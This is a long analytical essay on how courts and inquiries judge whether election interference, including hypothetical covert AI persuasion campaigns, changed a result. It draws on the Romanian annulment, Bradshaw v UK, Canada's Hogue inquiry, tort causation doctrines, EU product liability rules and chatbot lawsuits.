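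The European Commission opened formal proceedings against TikTok on 17 December 2024 under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. DailyBusiness.ro's *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok în contextul alegerilor din România* reported on 8 October 2026 that the case was still open and the Commission was still asking TikTok for evidence. The company could be fined up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. A Commission spokesman said the purpose of the proceedings was not to decide who should win an election, so even a finding against TikTok may leave the effect on the vote unresolved. In November 2026 the Commission announced preliminary findings against TikTok's main feed in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, but they concern harm to users' mental health.

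### Was the evidence good enough?

Defenders of the ruling can point to facts that don't depend on trusting the intelligence agencies. TikTok confirmed Peșchir's payments, and Georgescu filed a declaration of a zero budget with the electoral authority. Many of the paid posts carried no label, so voters couldn't know they were watching advertising. A lenient test is meant to deter hidden breaches of this kind.

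The court also had little time, because the documents became public four days before the run-off. If the judges had waited, they might have had to remove a president-elect, which would have caused even more turmoil than stopping the vote. According to Verfassungsblog, Romanian law had large gaps on how to handle such a case, so the court had to interpret its own powers.

However, the court took its facts from summaries written by the security services. Once these were declassified, the public could read the agencies' conclusions but couldn't check most of the data behind them. The court didn't discuss other explanations for Georgescu's rise, and it treated the summaries as established fact even though prosecutors had only just opened an investigation. Lasconi, who lost her chance to win the presidency in the run-off, called the decision "illegal and illegitimate".

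Georgescu complained to the European Court of Human Rights that the accusations were unsubstantiated and that he had had no chance to refute them. In *Călin Georgescu against Romania* (2025), the court declared the case inadmissible. The right to free elections in the European Convention on Human Rights covers the choice of a legislature, and the court found that Romania's president isn't part of one. The Convention's right to a fair hearing didn't apply either, because the dispute was about political rights rather than civil rights or a criminal charge. The court therefore never considered whether the evidence supported the annulment.

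The shortage of time excuses the lack of a full hearing more than it excuses the judges' failure to discuss votes. They already had the official count, and they could have compared the margins with the reported scale of the campaign in a page or two. Only 2,740 votes separated second and third place, so a "could have affected the outcome" test, like Austria's, would have been easy to meet. The published evidence does not meet the "more likely than not" test that the Venice Commission attributes to Romania.

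## Why do official inquiries rarely say whether interference changed a result?

Romania's judges inferred an effect on voters that nobody had measured. Official inquiries elsewhere have mostly described interference in detail but declined to say whether it changed who won. Inquiries in the United States, Britain and Canada did this to different degrees. In *Bradshaw and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2025), the European Court of Human Rights then had to decide what follows when nobody knows what effect interference had on British elections. All four reviews concern foreign governments rather than AI, but anyone reviewing a covert AI campaign would face the same problem.

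| Review | Question answered | Question left open |
|---|---|---|
| US intelligence agencies, 2017 | What did Russia do, and why? | Did it affect who became president in 2016? |
| UK Intelligence and Security Committee, 2020 | How serious is the Russian threat, and did the government look into it? | Did Russia affect the 2016 vote to leave the EU? |
| Canada's Foreign Interference Commission, 2024–25 | Did interference decide which party governed? | Did it decide any single district? |
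| European Court of Human Rights, 2025 | Did Britain do enough to protect its elections? | Did Russia affect any of them? |

### Nobody's job

In *Assessing Russian Activities and Intentions in Recent US Elections*, published in January 2017, the CIA, the FBI and the National Security Agency concluded with high confidence that Vladimir Putin had ordered a campaign to influence the 2016 presidential election. They did not assess its impact on the outcome, explaining that they study what foreign actors intend and do, not American politics or public opinion.

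Few people would want spy agencies analysing how their fellow citizens decide to vote, which is a reason for somebody else to judge whether interference changed a result. But the Senate Intelligence Committee's later inquiry into attacks on election systems didn't answer that question either. The committee saw no evidence that anyone had altered vote tallies or registration records, but that doesn't show whether Russian propaganda persuaded anybody. Academics were left to measure who had seen Russian posts and whether those people's views had shifted.

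Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee, a group of parliamentarians who oversee the intelligence agencies, published its report *Russia* in July 2020. It called the impact of any Russian attempt to influence the 2016 EU referendum "difficult – if not impossible – to assess" and didn't try to assess it. It did want to know whether Russia had tried to influence the vote, and it mainly complained that the government seemed not to have "seen or sought" evidence of successful interference. It asked for an assessment like the American one, which had appeared within two months of the 2016 presidential election. The government replied that it had seen no evidence of successful interference and that a retrospective assessment was unnecessary.

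"No evidence" can mean that somebody looked and found nothing, or that nobody looked. Only the first makes an effect less likely. The word "successful" is also a problem. Jeremy Wright, a minister, had explained it as a "material impact" on how people chose to vote, a much lower bar than changing the result. In 2019 another parliamentary committee, which covered digital policy and media, objected that nobody could define success in retrospect.

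That committee did have figures for reach. Anti-EU articles from the Russian state outlets RT and Sputnik had 134 million "potential impressions" on social media, compared with 33 million for content from the website of Vote Leave, the official campaign to leave. Potential impressions count the chances people had to see a link, so the RT and Sputnik total could be nearly three times the size of the British electorate even if few people read the articles.

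### What Canada could rule out

Canada's Foreign Interference Commission, a public inquiry led by the judge Marie-Josée Hogue, did address whether interference changed results. In her first report, in May 2024, Hogue found that foreign interference had not changed which party formed the government after the 2019 and 2021 elections. She thought it might have affected the results in a small number of districts, but she couldn't say so with certainty. Her final report, in January 2025, did not overturn either conclusion.

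The seat count explains much of the difference. In 2021 the Liberals won 160 seats and the Conservatives 119, so the Conservatives would have had to take 21 seats from the Liberals to become the largest party. Erin O'Toole, then the Conservative leader, estimated that interference had cost them up to nine. Even if all nine had gone to the Liberals because of interference, the Liberals would still have led by 151 to 128 without it. Nobody needed to know how many votes the interference had moved, because the largest effect anyone seriously claimed was too small to change which party came first. Germany's constitutional court had used the same kind of argument when it dismissed the votes of ineligible people in Berlin.

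Hogue had no such ceiling for Steveston–Richmond East, a district near Vancouver. Its Conservative member of parliament, Kenny Chiu, had proposed a register of people working to influence Canadian politics for foreign states. Before the 2021 election, false stories about the proposal spread in Chinese-language media and on the messaging app WeChat. Chiu lost by about 3,500 votes, so fewer than 1,800 switched votes could have changed the result. Hogue saw a reasonable possibility that the stories had affected the result, but did not conclude that they had. Voters also had ordinary reasons to stop supporting Chiu, and officials had not firmly established that the Chinese government was behind the stories.

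Hogue also looked at how the Liberals chose their 2019 candidate for Don Valley North, a Toronto district. The seat was safe for the party, so interference in the nomination could not have changed which party won the seat. It could still have changed who sat in parliament, and a local party vote is small enough that a few busloads of people could affect the result.

The national finding depended on a wide gap in seats and on interference that seemed confined to a few districts. Neither condition would hold if an AI campaign ran nationwide in a close election.

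### A threat without a measured effect

In *Bradshaw*, three former British MPs argued that Britain had breached the right to free elections by failing to investigate Russian interference and by having inadequate laws against it. A British judge had already rejected their claim, partly because there was no evidence that Russia had affected any election's outcome. They told the European court that the government could not rely on a lack of evidence when their complaint was that it had failed to look for any.

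The government also argued that a false post was inherently unlikely to change any individual's vote, since people vote for many reasons. That may be true of each post and each voter, but the combined effect could still change the result, as in the invented election, where switching one voter in 200 was enough.

The court accepted that interference by a hostile state could impair the "very essence" of the right to free elections, and that a real risk of this may oblige a state to act. Someone who brings such a claim needs "reasonable and convincing evidence of the likelihood" of that harm, not just suspicion. Because the test is about risk, the claimant doesn't have to show that a result changed. The judges thought the interference in Britain was intense enough that it could cause such harm. They relied on the two parliamentary reports and on the government's own statement that it was "almost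 certain" that Russian actors had tried to interfere in the 2019 election by spreading leaked documents online.

The applicants lost because of what Britain had done in response. The court said that the difficulty of measuring the effect of influence campaigns should not stop states from defending themselves. But it found no consensus on which measures they should take, and warned that measures against disinformation can turn into censorship. For these reasons it left states wide discretion. Britain had since passed three relevant laws and set up a taskforce, and the court credited it with "two thorough and independent investigations".

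That seems to give the committees too much credit. Both had finished their reports before the 2019 election and had concentrated on the referendum, which this right doesn't cover because voters weren't choosing a legislature. One had also explicitly declined to assess impact.

Pentney (2026), in *Disinformation, foreign interference and the right to free elections before the ECtHR*, argues that the court set future claimants a "potentially insurmountable hurdle" of proof while asking comparatively little of states. The claimants in *Bradshaw* had enough evidence of interference, but most of it came from parliament and the government. Citizens of a country with no official investigation would have far less. Judge András Jakab pointed out in a separate opinion that private individuals lack the technical and investigative means to find more. He thought the more proof of harm the court demands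 from them, the stronger the case for making states investigate. The majority recognised no freestanding duty to investigate, though a "flagrant failure" to investigate credible allegations could count against a state if it left the state unable to protect voters.

Before the judgment, *Disinformation and Democracy on the Docket* (Pentney and Shattock, 2025) criticised the court for focusing on individual candidates' rights at the expense of the electorate. That approach works poorly for influence campaigns, which can harm voters as a group without any one voter being able to show a personal loss. The applicants' solicitors, Leigh Day, reported in *European Court of Human Rights (ECHR)* that they had asked for the case to go to the court's Grand Chamber, partly over the duty to investigate.

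The discretion might narrow over time. In *Free Elections and “Turning Down the Noise” on Online Platforms*, John-Hopkins (2026) sees European rules converging in areas such as labels for synthetic content, open campaign funding and access to platform data, though he doesn't yet regard this as a settled consensus.

### The Latvian precedent

The court supported its doubts about measurement with a case about Latvia's 2006 parliamentary election. The People's Party, which ended up in government, had used an outside group called the Society for Freedom of Speech to exceed its spending limit by 506,583 lats, according to Transparency International's *TI Latvia* (2007). Several parties asked Latvia's Supreme Court to cancel the results. The Baltic Times' *New Democrats protest results of general elections* reported that one losing party, the New Democrats, cited party ratings as proof that "back-door"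 campaigning had heavily influenced the vote. Those ratings have the same weakness as the polls in Romania.

Latvia's Supreme Court let the results stand. Rodina and Karklina, in *Control over Legality of Parliamentary Elections*, explain that Latvian law puts the burden of proof on the challenger and gives the court seven days to rule. The judges held that a breach alone is not enough to overturn the results. By their standard, only something close to "election terror", in which a party coerces most voters, would have a real impact on the result. They also reasoned that a breach doesn't make an election unfree if people discuss it publicly before the vote, because voters can then take it into account.

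The New Democrats and another party took their complaint to the European court, which rejected it in 2007. The court reasoned that because political, economic, sociological and psychological factors also affect votes, it would be extremely hard, and perhaps impossible, to trace an "exact and real causal link" from overspending on advertising to a party's vote total. It repeated this reasoning in *Bradshaw*.

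The argument identifies a real difficulty but overstates it. An election result can have many but-for causes, so the advertising could be one even if the economy was another. Judging whether an effect exceeded the winning margin also doesn't require an exact count of the votes it changed. The European Court of Human Rights has been readier to consider results when the answer can be found in the votes themselves. Its guide to cases on free elections describes how it faulted Azerbaijan for annulling an election even though tampering by two officials had not changed the winner.

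### Warning voters before there is a result

If voters can take interference into account once they know about it, the best time to tell them is before they vote. Canada has had a procedure for this since 2019, the Critical Election Incident Public Protocol. During a campaign, a panel of five senior civil servants reviews intelligence about possible interference. It warns the public if incidents, alone or together, threaten the country's ability to hold a free and fair election.

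The panel applies this threshold test before there is a result. Its members consider how far the interference undermines a free and fair election, how much it could damage the election's credibility, and how confident they are in the intelligence.

The panel issued no warning in 2019 or 2021, despite the stories about Chiu. The drawback of a high threshold is that voters who see false stories don't learn that officials are worried. But an official warning can sway an election too. If the panel announced that China was helping one party, far more people might hear the announcement than had seen the Chinese posts, and that party could lose votes even if it had done nothing wrong.

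Officials can also publish facts that do not meet the threshold. During the 2025 campaign, they reported that a WeChat account linked to the Chinese Communist Party had spread posts about the prime minister, Mark Carney, and that the posts had received an estimated one to three million views. They did not declare that the election was under threat.

### Is silence on impact justified?

One argument for silence is that a bad estimate could do harm. Any figure would rest on contestable assumptions, and politicians would pick whichever end of the range suited them. The British government warned in *Bradshaw* that even a duty to investigate could draw state bodies into work that looked partisan. An official finding that a foreign power had chosen the government might also help that power. John-Hopkins notes that such operations often aim to erode trust in democratic institutions, and that politicians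 can use unverified claims of interference to discredit elections.

However, people can soon take the lack of a finding as a sign that interference had no effect. In Britain, ministers could say that they had seen no evidence of successful interference, even though a parliamentary committee doubted that they had looked for any. Delay also makes the question harder to answer, because people delete accounts and forget what they saw. Some of the best evidence belongs to technology companies, and Jakab wants the law to guarantee researchers access to it.

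These arguments are compatible. Caution is a good reason not to announce who would have won without interference when the evidence can't support a conclusion, but a poor reason not to collect evidence or rule out effects that are clearly too large to be plausible. If intelligence agencies shouldn't study voters, an independent body could do so with data that the government requires platforms to provide.

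### What a reviewer can report

An inquiry that reaches no verdict on the result can still report what the campaign attempted, how many people it reached and how they responded. In the invented election, which A won by 40,000 votes, an inquiry could report who paid for the covert AI campaign, what instructions the AI had, and that 500,000 voters received its messages. If the AI was a chatbot, its logs might show how many people replied and how long they kept talking, but they would not show how anybody voted.

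Each finding needs its own confidence level. All three American agencies were highly confident that Putin had ordered an influence campaign. The CIA and the FBI were also highly confident that he had tried to help Donald Trump by discrediting Hillary Clinton, but the National Security Agency was only moderately confident of this. An inquiry into an AI campaign might likewise be almost certain how many messages were sent but much less sure who was behind them.

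The reviewer could also work out how persuasive the campaign needed to be to change the result. Here it had to switch about 4% of the people it reached, a figure readers could compare with experimental findings. If the campaign had reached only 15,000 people, switching all of them would not have overturned the margin, so the reviewer could rule out a changed result unless those people had influenced others.

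## How does tort law treat harm with many contributing causes?

An inquiry can decline to say whether interference changed a result, but a judge hearing a claim for damages must decide whether the defendant caused the loss. Such claims belong to tort law, which makes people pay for harm they wrongfully cause. Claimants must usually pass the but-for test, which means proving that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's wrongful conduct. Judges have relaxed that test for workers who breathed dust from several sources and for patients whose doctors missed a cancer. Those claimants could prove that they were ill, and usually what had made them ill, but not whose fault it was. Someone suing over an AI campaign has a harder problem, because it is uncertain whether the campaign changed enough votes to affect the result.

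### When no single influence was needed

The but-for test gives odd results when there are more causes than the outcome needed. Suppose a candidate would have lost by 10,000 votes, but two groups, unaware of each other, run covert AI campaigns for her. Each campaign switches 20,000 voters from her opponent, and she wins by 70,000. With only one campaign she would still have won by 30,000, so neither is a but-for cause of her victory, although she would have lost with neither. The same problem arises with thousands of small influences. If 50,000 people each persuaded one voter to switch to her and she won by 30,000, none of those conversations was necessary for her victory.

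Courts rarely let wrongdoers escape liability because the harm would have happened anyway. When two people start separate fires that merge and burn down a house, and either fire would have been enough, both people are liable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, English-speaking courts also impose liability where there are three causes and any two would have been enough. One exception is *Burrage v. United States* (2014), in which the US Supreme Court threw out a heroin dealer's longer sentence for a customer's death because the customer had taken several drugs and might have died without the heroin.

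In 1985, the American legal scholar Richard Wright proposed a more general test, which defines a cause as a necessary element of a sufficient set (NESS) of conditions. Ingeborg Puppe had independently developed much the same idea in Germany (Wright and Puppe, *Causation*, 2016).

For example, an eleven-member committee passes a motion that needs six votes by 7 to 4. Seven people had each persuaded a different supporter, who would otherwise have voted no.

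1. Take away one act of persuasion and the motion still passes, 6 to 5. The but-for test therefore finds that none of the seven was a cause.
2. Now pick any six of the seven yes votes. Six are sufficient to pass the motion.
3. Remove one of those six and the remaining five are not sufficient, so each vote is necessary to the set of six.
4. Every yes vote belongs to at least one such set, so all seven votes are causes, and so are the seven acts of persuasion behind them.

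If a single company's chatbot had persuaded all seven, the but-for test would be enough, because without the company's campaign the motion would have failed by 11 to 0. Wright's NESS test matters when the influences came from different people, each of whom could otherwise say that the motion would have passed without them. Germany's Federal Court of Justice rejected such an argument in 1990, in a case about company directors who had unanimously decided not to recall a leather spray that was making customers ill. No director could escape responsibility by saying that the others would have outvoted him.

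Under NESS, persuasion can count as a cause even if it changed nobody's vote. Wright and Puppe hold that information contributed to a decision if the person considered it and it counted in favour of that decision. If a voter always meant to choose A but took a chatbot's argument as one more reason to do so, the argument would count as a contribution.

The test therefore makes causation easy to establish. A chatbot that won over one voter in a landslide would be among the causes of the victory. Wright accepts this and limits liability at a later stage, where a defendant is not liable if the harm would almost certainly have happened anyway for reasons that were nobody's fault. A candidate who would have lost anyway to lawfully won votes would still recover nothing, so a court in an election case would still have to ask the but-for question of whether the result would have been different without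 the unlawful influence.

Wright and Puppe disagree about whether a small contribution counts as a cause when a larger one was enough alone. Suppose a motion needs 200 votes, and one shareholder casts 200 for it while another casts 100. Wright counts both shareholders' votes as causes, because it can't matter whose votes made up the 200. Puppe counts only the larger shareholder's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, courts consistently hold the large contributor liable in cases like this but are inconsistent about the small one. A modest AI campaign running alongside a huge lawful one would be in the smaller shareholder's position.

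Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* grades causes by degree of responsibility. A voter's degree is 1/(*k* + 1), where *k* is the smallest number of other votes that must change before this voter's own becomes decisive. In the 7–4 vote, one other member would have to switch, so each supporter's degree is 1/2. It would be 1/6 after an 11–0 vote and 1/501 after a vote of 1,001 to 0. The measure captures the sense that a voter matters less in a landslide, but a court couldn't use it to divide damages, because the seven supporters' degrees in the 7–4 vote add up to 3.5 rather than 1.

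Whether judges treat one of very many small events as a cause depends on why they are asking. In the UK Supreme Court's *Financial Conduct Authority v Arch Insurance (UK) Ltd* (2021), businesses had insurance against losses from disease within 25 miles of their premises. The insurers argued that the government would have imposed the Covid-19 lockdown even if any one such area had been free of the virus. The court nevertheless treated all the Covid-19 infections in the country as equal causes of the lockdown. It compared them to 20 people who push a bus over a cliff when 13 or 14 would have been enough. But the judges were interpreting an insurance contract, where fault is irrelevant, and they said there was no general answer to whether one event among very many counts as a cause.

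### Dust and asbestos

British judges have relaxed the but-for test mainly for industrial disease. In *Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw* (1956), a steelworker had a lung disease from breathing silica dust. Some of the dust came from grinders whose extraction system his employer had illegally neglected, but most came from a hammer for which no extraction system existed. He couldn't prove that he would have stayed healthy without the grinder dust. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that he only had to prove that the grinder dust had made a "material contribution" to the disease, meaning more than a trivial one.

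A claimant who relied on *Bonnington* would have to prove that an AI campaign moved more than a handful of votes, but not that it moved more than the margin. The comparison is flawed because more dust makes the lungs worse, whereas extra votes for the winner don't harm the loser unless they change the result. The rule better fits outcomes that change by degrees, such as a region's vaccination rate.

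In *McGhee v National Coal Board* (1972), the House of Lords accepted weaker proof of causation. A brick kiln worker whose employer provided no showers cycled home covered in dust and developed dermatitis. His doctors could say that the lack of showers had increased the risk, but not that a shower would probably have prevented the disease. The court allowed him to recover damages.

Thirty years later, in *Fairchild v Glenhaven* (2002), the House of Lords applied similar reasoning to workers who developed mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos, after several employers had wrongly exposed them to it. Medical science can't determine which fibres caused the disease, as the UKSC Blog's *New Judgment* (2011) explains, so under the ordinary test each employer could have escaped liability by blaming the others. The Lords held each employer liable if it had materially increased the risk. In *Barker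 v Corus* (2006) they limited each employer's liability to its share of the risk, but within months Parliament restored full liability for mesothelioma.

The UK Supreme Court extended the exception in *Sienkiewicz v Greif (UK) Limited* (2011). Enid Costello's factory work had raised her exposure to asbestos by only 18% above what she breathed from the general atmosphere, according to the New Law Journal. The court found the employer liable and rejected its argument that it could be liable only if it had at least doubled her exposure.

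If this rule covered elections, a losing candidate would only have to show that an illegal AI campaign had materially increased her chance of losing. Nearly any competent campaign does that to its opponent, so judges would probably refuse to extend the rule. Courts have also limited the exception to cases where the possible sources of harm act in much the same way. In *Wilsher v Essex Area Health Authority* (1988), a hospital had given a premature baby too much oxygen. This was only one of five possible causes of his blindness, far fewer than a lost election has, and the House of Lords would not apply *McGhee*.

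### Paying for part of the harm

American courts faced the reverse of *Wilsher* with DES, a drug that doctors gave to pregnant women to prevent miscarriage. Some of the women's daughters developed cancer years later. The daughters knew that DES was responsible but not which of some 200 manufacturers had made their mothers' pills. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), California's Supreme Court let a daughter sue companies that together had a substantial share of the market. Each would pay in proportion to its own share unless it proved that it couldn't have made her mother's pills. New York's highest court went further in *Hymowitz v. Eli Lilly* (1989). As Wright and Puppe point out, it held companies liable even if they could prove that a particular mother had not taken their pills, because excusing them would have upset the proportions.

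Market-share liability could help if several companies' chatbots had told voters the same falsehood and the logs had disappeared. A court might then use each company's share of chatbot use in place of its share of sales. But chatbots differ in how persuasive they are, whereas DES pills were interchangeable. More importantly, the rule only determines which company should pay, so the claimant would first have to prove that she lost the election because of chatbots.

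Another approach is to compensate people for losing a chance of a good outcome instead of for losing the outcome itself. The House of Lords rejected this for medical negligence in *Gregg v Scott* (2005). A doctor had wrongly told Malcolm Gregg that a lump was harmless, and the delay in treating the cancer cut his chance of a cure from 42% to 25%. He lost by three votes to two because he would probably not have been cured even with prompt treatment. The majority worried that paying for lost chances would transform the law of negligence. It could also hurt some patients, since those who now receive full damages by proving that they would probably have recovered might receive only a percentage.

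Massachusetts's highest court took the opposite view in *Matsuyama v. Birnbaum* (2008). It objected that the ordinary rule lets careless doctors escape liability whenever the patient already had less than an even chance of survival. The jury had valued the loss of the patient's life at $875,000 and found that the failure to diagnose his stomach cancer had deprived him of a 37.5% chance of survival. His family therefore received 37.5% of that amount, or $328,125. The court limited its ruling to medical malpractice.

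In *Chaplin v Hicks* (1911), a contract case a little closer to an election, an English court allowed compensation for a lost chance of being chosen. Readers' votes had made Eva Chaplin one of 50 finalists in a contest for 12 acting jobs, but the organiser failed to give her a proper opportunity to attend the final selection. The court upheld her award of £100, although nobody could say whether she would have won.

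For a political candidate, the calculation would start from a forecast. If the forecast had her winning by half a percentage point, and such forecasts typically miss by three points (the standard deviation), her chance of winning was about 56.6%. An illegal campaign that moved the gap by one point against her would reduce that chance to 43.4%, a loss of about 13 percentage points. Even a small effect can therefore substantially reduce a candidate's chance of winning a close race, but calculating the loss requires an estimate of that effect.

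But the official count can show whether the shift mattered, which is rarely possible in medicine. If she lost by eight points, a one-point shift plainly made no difference, and it would be strange to pay her for a chance the count showed was worthless.

### Is there anything like a share price?

American investors who sue for fraud normally have to show that they relied on a false statement. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), a company had publicly denied merger talks that were under way, and shareholders sold their shares too cheaply. They could hardly have sued as a group if each had needed to prove that they read and believed the denials. The Supreme Court let judges presume reliance instead, because in an efficient market the share price reflects public information, so a lie that moves the price can harm an investor who never heard it.

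Investors can use the presumption only if the statement was public and important, the market was efficient, and they traded before the truth came out. In *Halliburton v. Erica P. John Fund* (2014), the Supreme Court held that defendants can rebut the presumption before a judge allows a class action to proceed, by showing that the statement did not affect the price. Even if the presumption survives, investors must separately prove that the false statement caused their loss.

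Like a share price, an election result affects everybody, including people who never saw the campaign. But markets record prices continuously, so an economist can compare the price just before and just after a statement, whereas officials count votes only once. Opinion polls are more frequent, but a poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about three percentage points, which would hide a campaign that switched one voter in 200. Betting market prices move by the minute, but they reflect what traders expect, and traders can't react to a campaign they don't know about.

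*Basic* lets a court skip the question of who was deceived because the stock price reflects the combined effect. But in a dispute over an AI campaign, nobody can observe the combined effect. *Basic*'s presumption would also fit chatbots badly because their conversations are private and differ from one user to the next.

### The EU's new presumptions

EUR-Lex's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) contains the European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers software, including AI systems, and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof of fault. The claimant must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but courts have to presume the link in either of two situations:

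- The product is defective, and the damage is of a kind that typically fits the defect.
- Even after the company has disclosed its evidence, the claimant faces excessive difficulties in proving the link, particularly because of technical or scientific complexity, but can show that the link is likely.

The preamble gives the example of a claimant who would otherwise have to explain the inner workings of an AI system. The company may rebut either presumption. If it fails to disclose relevant evidence when the rules require it, the court presumes the product was defective. The company also cannot reduce its liability because someone else's conduct contributed to the damage.

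None of this helps a losing candidate, because the directive compensates only for death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss of data not used professionally. According to its preamble, pure economic loss (financial loss without any such damage) does not create liability by itself. Only individuals can claim, so a political party couldn't. National laws may still compensate for other kinds of loss.

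A child who caught measles after a chatbot talked the parents out of vaccination would have suffered one of the listed kinds of damage. The family would still need to prove a defect or have one presumed, which might be difficult if the chatbot had worked as its makers intended. The preamble says that "information is not" a product, so the company could argue that the family was really complaining about the information the chatbot gave them.

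### Chatbots and social media before American courts

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a "substantial factor" in harming a young woman's mental health. The woman, known in court papers as K.G.M., had used Instagram and YouTube since childhood. The companies had pointed to other causes, such as her family life. The jury awarded her $3 million in compensation, with Meta responsible for 70%, as well as punitive damages.

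American courts often use the phrase "substantial factor" in cases with several causes. Weigand (2019), in *Tort Law—The Wrongful Demise of But For Causation*, objects that courts use it far too widely, and fears that it lets juries find causation where the defendant's conduct was neither necessary nor sufficient for the harm. The phrase gives jurors little help in deciding how much influence is substantial.

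Causation is also in dispute in *Raine v. OpenAI*. The parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide sued in California in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged their son. That November, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death, saying that he had been at risk for years before and that the chatbot had repeatedly urged him to seek help.

Each of these cases concerns one person, and the evidence can include chat logs, medical records and testimony from people who knew them. A losing candidate would have no comparable evidence about the thousands of voters who might have switched their votes.

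### Who could sue, and for what?

A claimant who could prove causation would still need to show a loss that the law compensates. A defeated candidate's most obvious loss is the office and its salary, but the US Supreme Court decided in *Taylor v. Beckham* (1900), a dispute over who was governor of Kentucky, that a public office is not property. Voters are in a weaker position, because they share the complaint that the wrong person is governing with millions of others, and American federal courts generally won't hear grievances that everybody shares. In *Bost v. Illinois State Board of Elections* (2026), the Supreme Court confirmed that candidates can challenge the rules for counting votes in their own elections, but Michael Bost was seeking different rules, not damages from someone who had influenced voters.

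Voters make up their own minds, but this is a smaller obstacle to showing causation than it seems. Under the conditions listed in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a later act by another person breaks the chain of causation only if that person acted very culpably and the defendant did not supply the motive. A persuaded voter has done nothing wrong and is acting on reasons that the campaign supplied.

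Protection of speech is a larger obstacle. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, allowed a mother's claim over her son's suicide to go ahead against the chatbot company Character Technologies. She was not prepared, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so the case won't resolve the issue. Political arguments that people write with an AI system's help would have a much stronger claim to protection. In the K.G.M. trial, the jurors had to ignore the content of the posts and videos and consider only how the companies had designed their platforms, but a claim about political persuasion could hardly leave out the content.

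*NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982) shows how speech protection can make causation harder to prove. From 1966, Black residents of a Mississippi county boycotted white merchants to demand racial equality. Some joined because speeches or social pressure persuaded them, and others because they feared violence. The state courts held the organisers liable for all the merchants' lost earnings over seven years. The US Supreme Court reversed the decision, ruling that the merchants could recover only the losses caused by violence or threats of violence, not those caused by peaceful persuasion. Someone suing over an AI campaign that mixed honest arguments with forged recordings of a candidate would probably have to show how many votes were won by the forgeries rather than the honest arguments.

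## When does a raised risk show what caused a single event?

Estimating how many votes a forged recording won would take statistics. Courts have seen statistical evidence of causation mostly in disease cases. Epidemiologists can show that an exposure raises the risk of a disease across a population, and a judge then has to decide whether it caused one patient's illness. Climate scientists have applied the same reasoning to single heatwaves. It can be applied to an election too, but the answer depends heavily on assumptions that are hard to check.

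### From cigarettes to chatbots

Researchers could not test by experiment whether smoking causes lung cancer, because they would have had to tell randomly chosen people to smoke for decades. Instead, they had to judge whether something else could explain why smokers had so much more cancer. In 1965 the British statistician Austin Bradford Hill, who had helped discover the link, listed nine things to consider: the strength of the association, its consistency across studies, its specificity, the timing, the dose-response relation, plausibility, coherence with other knowledge, experimental evidence, and analogy with known causes. Hill did not believe in "hard and fast rules of evidence" for causation, according to *Assessing causality in epidemiology*, and *The Bradford Hill considerations on causality* calls it ironic that his list became famous as a checklist.

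The strength of the association between smoking and lung cancer was especially persuasive. When smokers die of lung cancer at ten times the rate of non-smokers, any rival explanation must involve "some feature of life so intimately linked with cigarette smoking" that researchers should easily detect it. Evidence of AI persuasion is rarely that strong. If people who use a certain chatbot are 3% more likely to vote for candidate A, a slight difference in age or income between users and non-users could explain the gap.

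Timing carries over well, because a cause has to come before its effect and server logs often record when each message went out. It is more useful for ruling out a campaign as a cause than for proving that it worked. If A's support rose before the campaign began, the campaign can't explain that part of the rise. But support that rises afterwards may have other causes, so the growth of Georgescu's poll numbers in Romania alongside the TikTok campaign for him doesn't prove that the campaign caused it.

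A relation between dose and response can also be evidence of AI influence. Heavier smokers had more lung cancer, and if persuasive messages worked, people who saw fifty should have changed their opinions more than people who saw five. But a recommendation algorithm shows more of a candidate's videos to people who already watch them, so a high dose may be a result of support rather than its cause. The pattern is convincing only if something unrelated to the voters' opinions determined how much they saw.

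The evidence on AI persuasion is better than the early evidence on smoking in one respect, because it includes randomized experiments. Researchers can decide at random who talks to a persuasive chatbot, as Hackenburg and colleagues and Velez and colleagues did, so that the two groups differ only by chance in age, income and prior opinions. The evidence is weaker on consistency. Hill put most weight on similar results reached in quite different ways, but Velez and colleagues found a far larger effect from one open conversation than from eight weeks of covert arguments. A court would have to decide which of the two the campaign resembled.

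Specificity is hard to apply to elections. Hill thought the case for causation was strong when an association was limited to particular workers and particular kinds of disease, as with nickel refiners and cancer. But people vote for A for countless reasons, and a persuasive chatbot could affect a vote, a donation or nothing at all. A campaign that spread one distinctive false story would be closer to Hill's example, because anybody who believed the story probably got it from the campaign, directly or through others. Even then, believing the story may not have changed anybody's vote.

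All of this concerns general causation. For specific causation, a court also needs to know how large the effect is.

### Why courts look for a doubled risk

Suppose that 10,000 people take a drug and 30 of them develop a disease, while only 10 develop it in a similar group of 10,000 who don't take the drug. The relative risk is 30/10 = 3. About 10 of the 30 patients would presumably have become ill anyway, so the other 20, or two thirds, are in excess of what one would expect. This share is the attributable fraction. If *p*₁ is the probability of the disease with the exposure, *p*₀ is the probability without it and RR is the relative risk *p*₁/*p*₀, then

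attributable fraction = (*p*₁ − *p*₀)/*p*₁ = 1 − 1/RR = (RR − 1)/RR.

At a relative risk of 1.5, 33% of the cases among exposed people are in excess of the number expected without the exposure. The share rises to 50% at a relative risk of 2 and 90% at a relative risk of 10. About nine in ten of the lung cancers among the smokers in the 1950s research were therefore excess cases.

Doctors usually can't tell which patients are the excess ones. If a judge knows only that a patient is one of the 30, the natural estimate of the chance that the drug caused her illness is 20 in 30. That chance passes 50% when the relative risk passes 2, so American courts came to treat a doubled risk as the point where causation becomes more likely than not. In *Cook v. United States* (1982), a federal court in California reasoned this way about people who had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder,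 after a swine flu vaccination.

Schachtman Law's *Courts and Commentators on the Use of Relative Risks*, a list of such rulings compiled by a lawyer who defends companies, includes several on silicone breast implants. One court thought that a relative risk of 1.24 "was not worth serious consideration for proving causation". Another excluded an expert's opinion in 2001, noting that sufficient evidence required a relative risk above 2. Insurance schemes in some countries also use a doubling of risk to decide whether a worker's cancer counts as occupational, according to *Methods to recognize work-related cancer in workplaces*.

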